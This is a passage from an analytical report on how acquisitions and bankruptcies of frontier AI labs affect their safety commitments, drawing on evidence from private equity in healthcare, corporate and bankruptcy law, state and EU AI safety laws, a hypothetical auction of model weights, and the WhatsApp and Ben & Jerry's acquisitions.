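The most worrying results are for nursing homes. *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (Gupta, Howell and colleagues, 2021, revised 2023) uses records of 4.2 million patients on short stays between 2000 and 2017, all covered by Medicare, the US government's health insurance mainly for people over 65. Private equity firms bought 1,674 of the roughly 12,400 for-profit homes in the data, in 128 deals.

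After private equity firms bought nursing homes, the homes took in healthier patients, who cost less to look after, so their death rates looked better than they should have. In a plain difference-in-differences comparison, deaths during the stay or within 90 days of it rose by about 2%. To account for the change in patients, Gupta and colleagues used each patient's distance from a private equity home. People tend to choose a nursing home close to where they live (the median distance was 4.8 miles), so distance strongly affects whether a patient goes to a private equity home but has little to do with how ill she is. Comparing patients on that basis, they found that going to a private equity home raised deaths by 11%.

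Other findings suggest how this happened. Nursing assistants, who help patients move, wash and eat, worked 3% fewer hours per patient, but the homes employed more registered nurses, who handle the most medical parts of care. Sicker patients did about as well as before, and most of the extra deaths were among lower-risk patients, who may depend more on the assistants. Interest payments more than tripled, and the homes paid more in rent and in fees to their owners, but their reported net income did not change.

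The funds tended to buy larger homes in cities, with better-paying patients, and Gupta and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to a typical home. They found no sign that the homes were already getting worse before the purchases, and found that a few patients did slightly better under private equity.

The private equity industry's trade group, the American Investment Council, disputes the finding. A spokeswoman told CBS News that the study was inconsistent with other research, particularly on the COVID-19 pandemic. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge two studies in which private equity homes did as well as others in the pandemic, or better. Their own data end in 2017, and both findings can be right, since a home could handle an emergency well and still lose more patients in ordinary years. Gupta and colleagues also cite a study of five nursing home chains in Ohio that found little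 decline in quality but did not look at deaths.

The best-known hospital study, by Kannan, Bruch and Song (2023), used nearly 5 million Medicare hospital stays to compare 51 hospitals that private equity firms had bought with 259 similar hospitals that they had not bought. Complications that patients picked up in the hospital, such as infections and injuries from falls, rose by 25.4% at the acquired hospitals relative to the others. Harvard Medical School's *What Happens When Private Equity Takes Over a Hospital* reports that falls rose by 27% and that bloodstream infections from central lines, the tubes that deliver drugs into a large vein, rose by 38%.

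Infections after surgery doubled at hospitals bought by private equity firms, from 10.8 to 21.6 per 10,000 hospital stays, even though the hospitals did 8.1% less surgery (HealthDay, 2023). This estimate is less certain than the others because such infections are rare. Deaths in the hospital fell slightly, but the difference had disappeared 30 days after patients went home. A possible reason, given in the abstract reprinted by IVTeam, is that the private equity hospitals were admitting younger patients and fewer poor ones, and sending more patients on to other hospitals. The size of the effect is uncertain because only 51 hospitals were acquired and the buyers chose which ones. But the change in patients can't easily explain the increase in infections, since better-off patients should have had fewer complications.

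### Why the results differ

Private equity purchases of hospitals have also had better results. *Association Between Hospital Private Equity Acquisition and Outcomes of Acute Medical Conditions* covers more than 21 million Medicare patients with one of five conditions. For heart attacks, the death rate within 30 days was 1.4 percentage points lower after private equity purchases. There was no significant difference for the other four conditions. Treating heart attacks may pay well and hospitals may compete for these patients, so that a new owner gains by investing in their care, whereas few people choose a hospital for its record on falls. If so, private equity owners improved the care that brought in money and neglected other care, which is close to what Hart, Shleifer and Vishny predicted for private contractors.

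Acquisitions can change which patients a hospital treats. *The Impact of Private Equity Hospital Acquisitions on Maternal Health* (Jiao, 2025) compared 66 hospitals bought by private equity firms with 290 others, using records of more than a million births under Medicaid, the government insurance for people on low incomes. The acquired hospitals' share of these births fell by 12%, a change that a study of complications among the remaining patients would miss. Similarly, a new owner of a frontier AI lab could drop work that earns little and benefits outsiders, such as publishing safety research or giving evaluators access to models, without making any product worse.

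The effect of a new owner also depends on the old one. Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw found in 2021 that injuries fell by roughly 11% to 15% after private equity firms bought publicly traded companies. They argued that leaving the stock market freed managers from pressure to meet short-term profit targets. Most of the nursing homes had no such pressure to escape, and their new owners wanted profits sooner than the old ones had. Injuries also cost employers money. Cohn and Wardlaw had earlier found that a company's value was 6.1% lower for each standard deviation of extra injuries, so a fund that plans to sell a company has a reason to make it safer. A nursing home owner loses much less money when a patient dies a few months early, as long as the beds stay full.

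The law article *The Government Built It, and the Private Sector Came* cites research showing that private equity firms more often buy hospitals with better finances. The hospital studies therefore mostly show what happens when a healthy business gets a more demanding owner, and they are weak evidence about rescues like Stability AI's. A rescued company might otherwise have closed, which could be worse than a bad year under its rescuer.

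A change of legal form without a private equity fund seems to have less effect. Joynt, Orav and Jha (2014) compared 237 American hospitals that became for-profit between 2003 and 2010 with 631 similar ones that did not. The converted hospitals became more profitable, and the study found no difference in patients' death rates or in how well the hospitals followed standard treatments. These broad averages over Medicare patients would not reveal a change in a service that few people use. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that OpenAI's conversion must have made it less safe. That depends on what the new shareholders ask for, which the hospital studies suggest varies.

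The newest study, *Private Equity Acquisition in Primary Care and Avoidable Hospitalizations* (Dixit, Philips and colleagues, 2026), found no meaningful change in hospital stays among Medicare patients after private equity firms bought their family doctors' practices. Emergency room visits fell modestly. Poorer care from a family doctor might take years to lead to more hospital stays. Another possible explanation is that patients can leave a practice they dislike, whereas someone recovering in a nursing home can't easily move.

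How much choice customers have seems to matter in nursing homes too. Gupta and colleagues cite a study by Gandhi, Song and Upadrashta, who found that private equity increased nursing staff where homes faced more competition and cut it where they faced less. Competition may not keep AI labs safe, however. A nursing home can attract families by hiring more nurses, but a lab's customers gain little directly from its tests for catastrophic risks, and rivals can win those customers by being faster or cheaper.

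### Staff and projects after a purchase

These studies measure harm to patients and workers, but a lab's safety also depends on whether particular people stay. The best evidence on this is J. Daniel Kim's *Predictable Exodus*, which used US Census Bureau employment records to study acquisitions of technology startups. It compared employees who joined a company because it had bought their startup with people the same company had hired normally. About 33% of the acquired employees left within a year, compared with 12% of the regular hires. Kim's explanation is that the acquired employees, unlike the regular hires, had not chosen their new employer.

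If he is right, fewer people should leave after a license-and-hire deal than after a full purchase, since each employee gets an offer and can turn it down. But the offers may be hard to refuse if the startup is about to lose its leaders and most of its money. Two years is also too short a time to tell whether fewer people leave after these deals, and Noam Shazeer's departure from Google is only one case.

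Kim could not tell whether safety staff leave sooner than others, because census records don't show what people worked on. There is reason to expect that they do, since many chose a lab for its stated mission, the buyer is often a company they had already decided not to work for, and they have plenty of other offers. The departures from xAI after its sale to SpaceX fit this pattern, but they are too few to show whether it holds generally.

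Buyers sometimes shut down the projects they acquire. *Killer Acquisitions* (Cunningham, Ederer and Ma, 2021) tracked thousands of drug projects, some of which passed to a new company through an acquisition. Acquired projects that would have competed with one of the buyer's own drugs were about 23% less likely to continue than those that would not. The paper estimates that between 5.3% and 7.4% of the acquisitions in its sample were "killer acquisitions", made to stop a future rival. The researchers could track the projects because companies have to report clinical trials and drug registries record each project's progress. However, they had to infer the buyers' motives from the pattern, and some of the projects may have been dropped for good scientific reasons.

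Safety research isn't a rival product, so a lab has no reason to buy a company to stop its safety research. The closest case is a lab that buys a firm whose tools test its models, as OpenAI did with Promptfoo. The larger risk is that the buyer cancels safety research because it brings in no revenue, which Cunningham and colleagues did not study. Cancelling a project could also make the world safer. If a large lab bought a smaller one and dropped its plans for a more powerful model, the AI race would have one fewer competitor, and regulators who object to this on competition grounds might be making the race worse.

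### Whether AI labs are a fair comparison

Nobody appears to have published a study of AI acquisitions like the one Kannan and colleagues did for hospitals, and one practical reason is that it would need a lot of data. If a frontier lab had a serious incident once every two years on average, and a sale doubled that rate, researchers would need nearly 50 years of lab operation under new owners, and as many under the old ones, to be reasonably likely to distinguish the increase from chance. If half of the twelve companies in METR's comparison were sold tomorrow, collecting that much data would take about eight years, by which time the models would be very different from today's.

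Rose faced the same problem with fatal crashes and turned to smaller incidents, which are more common. AI researchers could do the same with failed safety tests, model misbehavior and security breaches. But Rose warned that careful airlines may report more of their incidents than careless ones, and this bias would be worse for labs, which mostly decide for themselves what to publish. A lab that writes about an escaped test, as OpenAI eventually did, would look more dangerous in such data than one that says nothing. Aviation addressed this with a legal definition of an accident and a government agency to investigate accidents.

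Publishing good data would not be enough by itself. The US government gives every nursing home a rating of one to five stars, and homes' ratings fell after private equity firms bought them. But earlier research cited by Gupta and colleagues found that families responded weakly to such ratings or not at all. Scorecards of AI labs' commitments, like the one Wang and colleagues made, probably affect customers even less, because customers are not the ones at risk.

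The buyers also differ. Private equity funds borrow heavily and plan to sell, while Google has kept DeepMind since 2014 and covered its losses. In nursing homes, quality fell mostly in homes with more financial liabilities, which suggests that debt caused much of the decline. These studies therefore apply poorly to Google's purchase of DeepMind. SpaceX's purchase of xAI is a closer match because SpaceX is heavily in debt, but Musk has shown no sign of wanting to sell.

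Staff cuts also work differently at AI labs. A nursing home can cut its many assistants' hours by 3%, but a safety team of three, about the size of xAI's before its sale, loses a third of its staff when one person leaves. Changes at labs are therefore likely to be sudden and to depend on a few individuals, and averages over thousands of workplaces are least useful for predicting such changes. Safety researchers also have more power than nursing assistants, since they can leave for a rival within weeks and their resignations make the news. A buyer that wants to keep its other researchers may have to treat the safety researchers well.

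Comparing AI labs with these industries probably makes the labs look safer than they are, because labs have weaker incentives to prevent harm. Airlines lose passengers and pay more for insurance after a crash, and employers lose money when workers get hurt, yet both still became less safe when money was short. A lab that skips a test for dangerous capabilities has less to lose, since most of the harm would fall on outsiders.

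The size of these effects is harder to apply to AI labs than their direction. Most of the changes in these studies are between 5% and 25%, and the companies studied are inspected and follow detailed rules on staffing, maintenance or training. Rose found the weakest link between profits and accidents at the largest airlines, and one of her explanations was closer inspection. She thought regulators could use her results to decide which airlines to inspect more often. To do the same for AI, a regulator would need to know how much cash each lab has left and how many people work on safety there, and its inspectors would need access to the labs.

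## Which commitments the law makes a buyer or a bankrupt company keep

Airlines and nursing homes must follow the same safety rules whoever owns them. Frontier labs wrote most of their safety commitments themselves, so a new owner has much more freedom to drop them. How much freedom depends largely on whether the buyer acquires the company or only its assets, and on whether the lab is in bankruptcy.

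### Buying the company or buying its assets

When a buyer acquires a lab's shares, the lab remains the same legal person. It still owes its debts, its contracts still bind it, and anyone who could sue it before the sale can sue it afterward. Some contracts let the other party leave if control of the lab changes, but a testing firm or customer has to negotiate that right before anyone makes an offer.

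An asset buyer normally takes on only the liabilities it agrees to. Ballard Spahr's *The Art of the Bad Deal* (2020) cites a Supreme Court opinion, then 130 years old, in which the court was surprised that anyone could imagine a different rule. The rule works reasonably well for debts, because the seller can pay its creditors out of the sale price, but it works badly for a promise about how to handle a model, which the seller can't keep after selling the model.

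Courts sometimes make the buyer answer for the seller's liabilities anyway, under a doctrine called successor liability. It has four traditional grounds:

- The buyer agreed to take on the liability, either in writing or by its conduct. Freshfields, a law firm, notes that conduct can count even when the purchase agreement disclaims the liability.
- The sale was really a merger. Courts look at whether the seller's owners kept a stake, whether the business carried on, and whether the seller dissolved.
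- The buyer is a "mere continuation" of the seller, in effect the same company under another name.
- The parties arranged the sale to cheat the seller's creditors.

It is hard to predict whether a court will hold the buyer of a company's assets liable for the company's debts. West's *The Muddy Bog That Is Successor Liability* discusses Hunter Boot USA, whose assets went to two separate buyers. Neither took over its lease, and the landlord sued both for the unpaid rent. A trial court dismissed the case, but an appeals court revived it on the theory that the buyers might be a mere continuation of the company. Texas has largely abolished by statute the exceptions, such as mere continuation, that make buyers liable for a seller's debts.

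Some states add a fifth ground for holding a buyer liable when a product causes injury. In *Product Line Exception to Successor Non-Liability*, Thomas (2018) traces it to a 1977 California case in which a man who fell from a defective ladder sued the company that had bought the ladder maker's business. The Washington Court of Appeals (2025) asks whether the buyer acquired nearly all of the old company's assets and left a shell, whether it presents itself to the public as the same business, and whether it benefits from the old company's goodwill. A buyer that took over a whole lab and kept selling its chatbot under the same name might meet this test, so a person harmed by an older version could have a claim against the buyer. Microsoft probably would not have met it after hiring Inflection's team, because Inflection kept its chatbot and stayed in business.

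Taft's *Successor Liability Risks in Asset Purchase Agreements* notes that a buyer runs a greater risk of successor liability when the seller is insolvent, because the victims have no one else to collect from. These rules may therefore make a buyer examine a distressed lab's past more closely.

Successor liability does much less to preserve a lab's promises about the future than to preserve claims for past harm, because it moves a liability from one company to another and a voluntary pledge usually creates none. A user harmed by a chatbot has a claim that a court could pass on to the buyer, but someone who merely read the lab's safety framework and trusted it had no claim against the seller.

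### Directors and the highest bid

Directors of an ordinary Delaware corporation have little freedom to choose the safer buyer. The rule comes from a 1985 fight over the cosmetics company Revlon. Its board resisted a hostile bidder, Pantry Pride, and made a deal with Forstmann Little, an investment firm that had promised to support the value of some notes Revlon had issued. The Delaware Supreme Court ruled against the board, holding that once a sale was inevitable, the directors became "auctioneers charged with getting the best price for the stockholders" and could not give up part of that price to protect the noteholders.

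Suppose two companies offer cash for a lab that is an ordinary corporation. One bids $55 billion and plans to close the safety team. The other bids $50 billion and would give the team a contractual veto over releases. The board would have to take the $55 billion unless it doubted that the higher bidder could complete the deal. The public is in the same position as the noteholders, but without a contract. The Revlon duty does not force a board to sell, however, and it usually doesn't apply when shareholders are paid in the stock of a widely held company.

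The directors of a PBC could accept the $50 billion offer because they have to weigh the public purpose and the people the company affects as well as the shareholders' money. A court will generally accept their decision if they were well informed, had no personal stake and did not act irrationally. Most lawyers infer that the Revlon duty does not bind such a board in the usual way, although Delaware's courts do not seem to have decided this in a contested sale. The same discretion also protects directors who accept the $55 billion offer.

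A company can also stop being a PBC more easily than it once could. Delaware used to require the approval of two-thirds of the shares, but since 2020 a simple majority has been enough unless the company's charter requires more. Labs can add their own obstacles. For example, OpenAI needs its nonprofit's written approval to change its mission, under its memorandum with California's attorney general.

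Only shareholders, not the people the public purpose is meant to benefit, can sue a PBC's directors for failing to balance these interests. In an unlisted company, they must own at least 2% of the shares to do so. A buyer that acquires all the shares becomes the only party that can enforce the public purpose, and it can vote alone to delete that purpose. PBC status is therefore most useful while directors are choosing a buyer. After a complete sale, it protects very little unless someone else keeps a special share with power over the charter.

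### What the AI safety laws require after a sale

California's Senate Bill 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), contains no clause on a change of owner. The law still covers a lab after a share purchase, because it applies to whoever trained the model and the lab is still the company that did so.

A rich buyer can bring a lab under heavier duties. Only a "large frontier developer" must publish and follow a safety framework, and a developer counts as large if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A startup with $50 million in revenue would therefore qualify if Google bought it. Conversely, if a failing independent lab's revenue drops to $400 million, its duty to have a framework lapses the following year, perhaps just as it starts cutting its safety staff.

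Asset sales leave a larger gap. The law defines a frontier developer as a person who "has trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model, using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. This definition does not clearly cover a company that buys finished weights and only runs the model or adapts it with a little more training. The gap matters less if the buyer is another frontier lab, which already needs a framework for its own frontier models. That framework would arguably have to include a model it had bought.

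An earlier text of the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* addressed this problem by making anyone who received full intellectual property rights in a model responsible for it. However, a seller could have kept a minor right and so prevented the responsibility from moving to the buyer. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it to bring it closer to California's law, as the law firm Davis Polk explains. The replacement, which Hochul signed on 27 March 2026 according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, defines developers much as California does and omits the clause on transfers.

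New York still requires a large developer to file a statement naming its main owners and to renew it whenever ownership of a frontier model changes hands. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) has the same rule. A share purchase does not transfer the model to another company, but it would change the list of owners, and a material change also requires a new statement. Neither law requires notice before a sale or lets the state block one.

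| | California | New York | Illinois | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of framework duty | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 | On signing; the EU has enforced the underlying law since August 2026 |
| Can a new owner rewrite the framework? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, but it must remain "state-of-the-art" |
| Duties after a material rewrite | Publish the new text and a justification within 30 days | Same | Same | Record what changed and why; give the EU's AI Office the full text within five business days |
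| Notice when a model changes owner | None | New ownership statement | New ownership statement | None in the rules on frameworks |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the underlying law |

Under the three state laws, a buyer could replace the lab's framework on the day it completes its purchase and publish its reasons four weeks later. The laws set no standard for a good reason. Until the lab changes the framework, it must comply with the old one, and it must not make materially misleading statements about its compliance. Only the state attorneys general can sue for the fines. California's law also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract, so a lab that took a Pentagon contract to raise money might escape some of its state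 duties.

Illinois's law will make a weakened safety operation easier to spot. It goes further than the other two states' laws by requiring an independent audit every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The auditor must assess the lab's internal controls, including whether the senior people responsible for compliance have real power. If a new owner kept the framework but sidelined those people, the auditor should report it. The first audits are due in 2028.

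The EU comes closest to setting a minimum that a buyer can't lower. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio et al., 2025) contains the safety rules that xAI and other labs have signed. A signatory must reassess its safety framework if it has reason to think that the framework's adequacy, or its own adherence to it, "has been or will be materially undermined". A sale in which the lab lost most of its safety team would seem to qualify, though the Code's examples don't include such a case. Signatories also promise to give the people responsible for risk enough staff, money and computing power, which matters especially for a lab that is running out of cash.

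But a company that buys only a model hasn't signed anything. It has duties under the EU's AI Act only if it counts as the model's provider. The European Commission's *General FAQ* defines a provider as a company that develops a model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. Someone who modifies another company's model becomes a provider only by using more than a third of the original training compute. The FAQ doesn't cover a company that buys a finished model and relaunches it under a new name. The Commission's guidance isn't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

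### Suing over a broken public promise

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can sue companies for deceiving consumers, and the states have similar laws. The FTC has to show that a company's claim would probably mislead reasonable customers about something important to their choices. If a lab falsely says that it tests every model for biological risks before release, the claim could be deceptive. A promise to pause development in future is harder to challenge, because a company that changes its mind has not necessarily deceived anyone, unless it never meant to keep the promise.

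These laws can cover a company's statements about its conduct as well as its products. In 1998 the activist Marc Kasky sued Nike in California, claiming that its public statements about working conditions in its suppliers' factories were false. The state's highest court let the suit go ahead in 2002, and Nike settled for $1.5 million. In 2004 California's voters limited such suits to people who had lost money or property. A member of the public worried about a lab's broken safety promise would rarely meet that test, which leaves the matter to public officials.

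Officials have been strictest when customers gave something up because they relied on a promise. In 2004 the FTC acted against Gateway Learning, the company behind Hooked on Phonics, which had promised not to rent out its customers' details. Gateway rented them out anyway, then rewrote its privacy policy to allow rentals of data it already held. Under the settlement it gave up the $4,608 it had earned from the rentals. Gateway could have changed its policy for new customers, but not for those who had handed over their data under the old one.

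Safety frameworks rarely involve that kind of exchange, so a new owner can usually change one for the future. Leaving old promises online while ignoring them is riskier, because customers may still rely on them. The simplest way to comply is to take the page down. An FTC settlement order is harder to escape and can bind a company under its next owner, as Twitter's did.

### What bankruptcy changes

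Under chapter 11 of the US Bankruptcy Code, a company usually keeps running its business while a court supervises its debts. Under chapter 7, a trustee sells the company's remaining assets. In both cases, most lawsuits and debt collection against the company stop immediately.

**Section 363** lets the company sell assets with the court's approval, often "free and clear" of other people's claims to them. This can defeat successor liability. When American Airlines bought TWA's assets out of bankruptcy in 2001, former flight attendants held travel vouchers from a discrimination settlement, and a federal appeals court ruled that American did not have to honor them.

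The protection is incomplete, and Basile and Joy warn in *What You Don't Know Can Hurt You* that people can overestimate the courts' power to eliminate such claims. In 2012 a federal court in New York let a delivery driver sue the buyer of a bankrupt truck maker's business over a crash in a truck the company had built before its bankruptcy. She had crashed years after the sale, so nobody could have notified her of it in time to object. People harmed by a model long after its sale could make the same argument.

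Section 365 of the US Bankruptcy Code lets a bankrupt company reject contracts that both sides are still performing. The other party generally can't force the company to perform. It can claim damages for breach, but usually as an unsecured creditor, and may recover only a small fraction of what it is owed. The company can instead keep a contract and transfer it to the buyer if it makes up any missed payments. Licensees of intellectual property can often keep using what they licensed even if the company rejects the license. The law also overrides most clauses that take effect because a company goes bankrupt, so an agreement that a lab would delete its weights if it became insolvent would probably be unenforceable in bankruptcy.

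Public authorities are in a stronger position than contract partners. Under section 362(b)(4), a government can keep enforcing its safety and regulatory laws during a bankruptcy. It can ask a court to order the company to comply, but must wait with other creditors to collect a fine. Another federal statute, 28 U.S.C. 959(b), requires whoever is running the bankrupt business to follow state law as its owner would have to. Some courts apply this only while the business is operating, not when a trustee is just selling it off.

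The most important case on dangerous property is *Midlantic* (1986). Quanta Resources, a waste oil processor, went bankrupt holding hundreds of thousands of gallons of oil contaminated with toxic chemicals called PCBs. Its trustee could not find a buyer for a site in New York and abandoned it, removing the guards and shutting down the fire-suppression system. The state had to clean it up. The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that a trustee may not abandon property in violation of a law "reasonably designed to protect the public health or safety from identified hazards". The majority said this was a narrow exception to the trustee's power to abandon property and did not cover speculative future violations.

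### Customer data as a test

Bankruptcy courts have dealt with privacy policies more than with any other kind of public promise. Toysmart, an online toy store majority-owned by Disney, had told customers that it would never share their information with third parties. It failed in 2000 and advertised its customer list for sale. The FTC sued, then agreed to a settlement that would have allowed a sale only to a company in a related business that adopted Toysmart's policy. Dozens of states objected that even this would break the promise, and the judge declined to approve conditions on a sale before there was a buyer. In 2001 a Disney subsidiary paid $50,000 for Toysmart to destroy the list.

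Under a law Congress passed in 2005, a bankrupt company whose privacy policy forbids the transfer of customers' personal data can sell the data only if the sale is consistent with the policy or the court approves it after a hearing. Before approving the sale, the court must appoint a consumer privacy ombudsman to advise it and find no sign that the sale would break other laws.

The bankruptcy of 23andMe, a genetic testing company, was a harder test of these rules. The company entered chapter 11 in March 2025 with data on about 15 million customers. The drug company Regeneron won an initial auction with a bid of $256 million, but a nonprofit led by Anne Wojcicki, 23andMe's co-founder, then offered $305 million. More than two dozen states sued, arguing that no one could sell customers' genetic data without their consent. The court approved the sale to the nonprofit in June. The buyer had promised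 to keep the existing privacy policy and let customers delete their data, and had offered further protections during the case.

23andMe's policy had warned customers that the company might transfer their data in a bankruptcy. The buyer still accepted the policy's limits, probably because regulators were watching and customers could delete their data. This is encouraging for other kinds of promises. But the case doesn't show how a judge would choose between a higher price and a more trustworthy buyer, because the bidder with the closest ties to the company also offered the most money.

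AI companies have since become interested in buying records from failed businesses. SpaceX has held informal talks about buying customer and operational records from troubled or defunct startups to train Grok, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in *SpaceX weighs buying data from troubled startups to train its AI models* (Constantin, 2026). The talks may not lead to a deal. Google had earlier offered $10 million for the records of the collapsed airline Spirit, including 100 million emails and 500 million Teams messages, but another bidder offered more.

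The 2005 rules would do little to protect such archives. Congress wrote them in response to a recent abuse, and they cover information that people gave a company to get something for personal or household use. They do not cover staff emails or most records about business customers, which is the kind of data the next buyers want.

### An auction of model weights

Imagine a frontier lab called Halden, a Delaware PBC with debts of $6 billion. It had revenue of $800 million last year, but it has lost its largest customers and expects only $300 million this year. It signed the Seoul commitments, published a safety framework, and hired an outside firm to test each new model. In October it enters chapter 11 and puts the weights of its models up for auction. There are three bids:

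- A rival frontier lab offers $2 billion.
- A data center company that has never trained a model offers $2.4 billion.
- A nonprofit that would lock the weights away offers $1.5 billion.

Halden's directors now have to get as much as they reasonably can for its creditors. The court can accept a lower bid that is "otherwise best", but judges normally do this when the highest bidder might not be able to pay. Bankruptcy law has no rule for how much money safety is worth, so the data center company will probably win.

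Halden's Seoul pledge does not survive the sale, because the buyer never signed it and no one had a claim under it that a court could transfer. Halden is still a signatory, but it no longer has a model the pledge could apply to.

California's law requires Halden to comply with its **safety framework** while it operates, because last year's revenue makes it a large developer. The attorney general can go to court to enforce this despite the bankruptcy. Halden can still rewrite the framework if it publishes its reasons. This year's revenue is below $500 million, so on 1 January Halden stops being a large developer and no longer has to have a framework. If the auction runs into February, that duty will end before the sale is complete. The buyer isn't bound by any part of the framework unless it agrees to be.

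The testing contract lasts only if someone wants to pay for it. Halden can reject it to save money, which leaves the testing firm as an unsecured creditor. The buyer could ask to take it over, and might do so if it plans to sell the model to banks or hospitals. By contrast, a cloud provider with a license to run Halden's model could probably keep using it, even after the testing firm had lost its right to check the model.

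Halden's **charter** stays with the company after its assets are sold, so its public purpose does not attach to the weights. Shareholders would normally vote on a sale of nearly all a company's assets, but a court can approve a bankruptcy sale without their vote. A trust or nonprofit with a special share would therefore lose much of its power just as control of the technology passed to a buyer. Bankruptcy law requires a nonprofit to follow state charity law when it transfers property, but Halden is for-profit. At a lab with OpenAI's structure, that rule would clearly apply if the nonprofit went bankrupt, but might not if only the for-profit company did.

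Halden's statutory duties continue while it operates, but they may not apply to the buyer. The buyer, a data center company, has trained no frontier model, so it appears to fall outside all three states' definitions of a developer. New York's regulators could argue only that the buyer is subject to the penalty for operating a large model without the required ownership statement, because that penalty applies to "any person", though the duty to file belongs to large developers. The Illinois General Assembly used the same wording and set the fine at $1,000 a day, which is trivial compared with a $2.4 billion purchase. If the rival lab had won, it would have had to follow its own framework, which might have been better or worse than Halden's.

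The weights also need guarding during the months before the sale, when Halden's security staff have good reason to look for other jobs. Lenders who finance a company in chapter 11 usually approve its budget, so they may decide how many of those staff it can keep. The lenders share the public's interest in preventing theft, because the weights would sell for much less at auction if a copy had been stolen.

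If a model attracts no bids, keeping it secure costs money and earns nothing, as with Quanta's oil. A state could use *Midlantic* to argue that Halden may not stop protecting the model. But Quanta's trustee had broken detailed rules on toxic waste, while California requires only that a large lab describe and follow its own practices for securing unreleased weights. A judge might also find the danger from stolen weights too speculative. No court appears to have ruled on this.

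### Rules for a failing lab

No legislature appears to have proposed special insolvency rules for AI labs in 2025 or 2026, and the three state laws contain none. Other dangerous or essential industries have such rules. Large American banks must file plans for their own orderly failure, known as living wills, and owners of nuclear power plants must set aside money to dismantle them. Similar rules could require a lab to reserve enough cash to guard its model weights for a year, or to name in advance a custodian that could take them.

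Some of this might not need a new law. New York and Illinois let their regulators decide what else the ownership statement must contain, so either state could try asking large labs what would happen to their weights in a bankruptcy. Another modest step, modeled on the 2005 privacy rules, would be an ombudsman who advises the court on the safety of each bidder. Congress would have to create the role, and the ombudsman could only advise, but someone would be responsible for raising safety in court.

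The gap for buyers may be easier to close. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after, whether to update the law's definitions, including that of a frontier developer. It could suggest adding anyone who acquires a frontier model, as New York's earlier text did, but without the exception that would have let a seller block the transfer by keeping a minor right.

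## Promises made when WhatsApp, Ben and Jerry's and Twitter were sold

Frontier labs are too young to show how a promise made at a sale holds up over a decade or two, but some consumer companies have a longer record. Unilever signed a contract with Ben & Jerry's in 2000 that is still being litigated, and Facebook gave public assurances about WhatsApp in 2014. Elon Musk bought Twitter in 2022, when it was already under a government privacy order.

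### WhatsApp: a public promise about data

Facebook agreed in February 2014 to buy WhatsApp, a messaging service with about 450 million users, for $19 billion. WhatsApp's founders, Jan Koum and Brian Acton, disliked advertising and collected little information about users. Koum wrote on the day of the announcement that nothing would change for users and there would be no ads. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, said the company was "absolutely not going to change plans around WhatsApp", according to PhoneArena's *FTC approves Facebook's acquisition of WhatsApp*.

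Users had no contract with Facebook on this point, but the US Federal Trade Commission could treat a broken promise as deception. In April 2014 the FTC told both companies in a letter that WhatsApp had to keep its privacy promises whoever owned it. WhatsApp would need users' affirmative consent before materially changing how it used data it already held. According to the law firm Hunton, the FTC noted that WhatsApp's promises went further than Facebook's.

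In August 2016 WhatsApp announced that it would share users' phone numbers and other account data with Facebook, partly to target ads. Existing users had 30 days to opt out of having their data used for ads. EPIC (2016), a privacy group, complained to the FTC, and a coalition letter filed by the Center for Digital Democracy (2016) cited the agency's position that companies need users to opt in before changing how they use data already collected. WhatsApp could reply that users had agreed to the new terms on screen. The FTC appears never to have sued over the change. Facebook paused its use of European users' data for ads that November, after privacy regulators there objected.

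The European Commission, which had approved the merger, imposed the one large penalty over the 2014 assurances. Facebook had told the Commission that it could not reliably match WhatsApp accounts to Facebook accounts automatically. In May 2017 the Commission found that Facebook's staff had known in 2014 that such matching was possible, and fined the company €110 million, about half a percent of what it had paid for WhatsApp. The fine was for misleading the Commission, not for breaking a promise to users, and the merger approval stood.

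The founders had a stronger promise, a contract clause that would have given them all their remaining stock at once if Facebook started making money from WhatsApp without their consent. Acton left in September 2017 and told Forbes a year later that he had tried to use the clause. Facebook's lawyers answered that the company was only exploring its options. He did not sue, and gave up about $850 million. Koum left in 2018. The clause would not have protected users' data even if Acton had won.

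WhatsApp's other privacy protections fared better. In April 2016, about 18 months after Facebook completed the purchase, WhatsApp finished adding end-to-end encryption, which prevents the company from reading messages. It has kept the encryption since, and it did not introduce ads until June 2025. Removing encryption would require changing software that outside researchers inspect, whereas a company can redirect account data with a new policy.

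### Ben & Jerry's: a mission board inside a larger company

Unilever, the consumer goods company, offered $43.60 a share for Ben & Jerry's in April 2000, or $326 million in all (Unilever, 2000). The founders, Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield, have often said that the law forced them to sell. The law professors Antony Page and Robert Katz dispute this, partly because Vermont had amended its company law in 1998 to let directors weigh the interests of employees, suppliers and the community.

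The directors did bargain for more than the price. Cohen (2022), in *Declaration of Ben Cohen*, put the merger agreement before a court. Its main terms were these:

- The board has eleven seats. Seven belong to independent directors who choose their own successors, two to an outside investment group, one to Unilever and one to the chief executive.
- Unilever may remove an independent director only if a majority of the independent directors ask it to in writing.
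- The board has "primary responsibility" for the social mission and for the integrity of the brand. A majority can block new products, changes in ingredients, marketing and licensing that it reasonably finds inconsistent with the brand.
- The company gives at least $1.1 million a year to charity, adjusted for inflation and sales.
- Unilever controls everything else, including the finances. It settles the annual business plan if the two sides disagree, and it can replace the chief executive after consulting a committee of the board.

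Unilever promised to make no large layoffs for two years and to keep Ben & Jerry's in Vermont for five, but the board's powers had no time limit. Unilever's chief counsel at the time said, "It isn't like Unilever can run out the clock." The quotation comes from the Ben & Jerry's Foundation's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026), a brief that argues the independent directors' side. The brief also credits the board with keeping a Vermont plant open and resisting cheaper ingredients.

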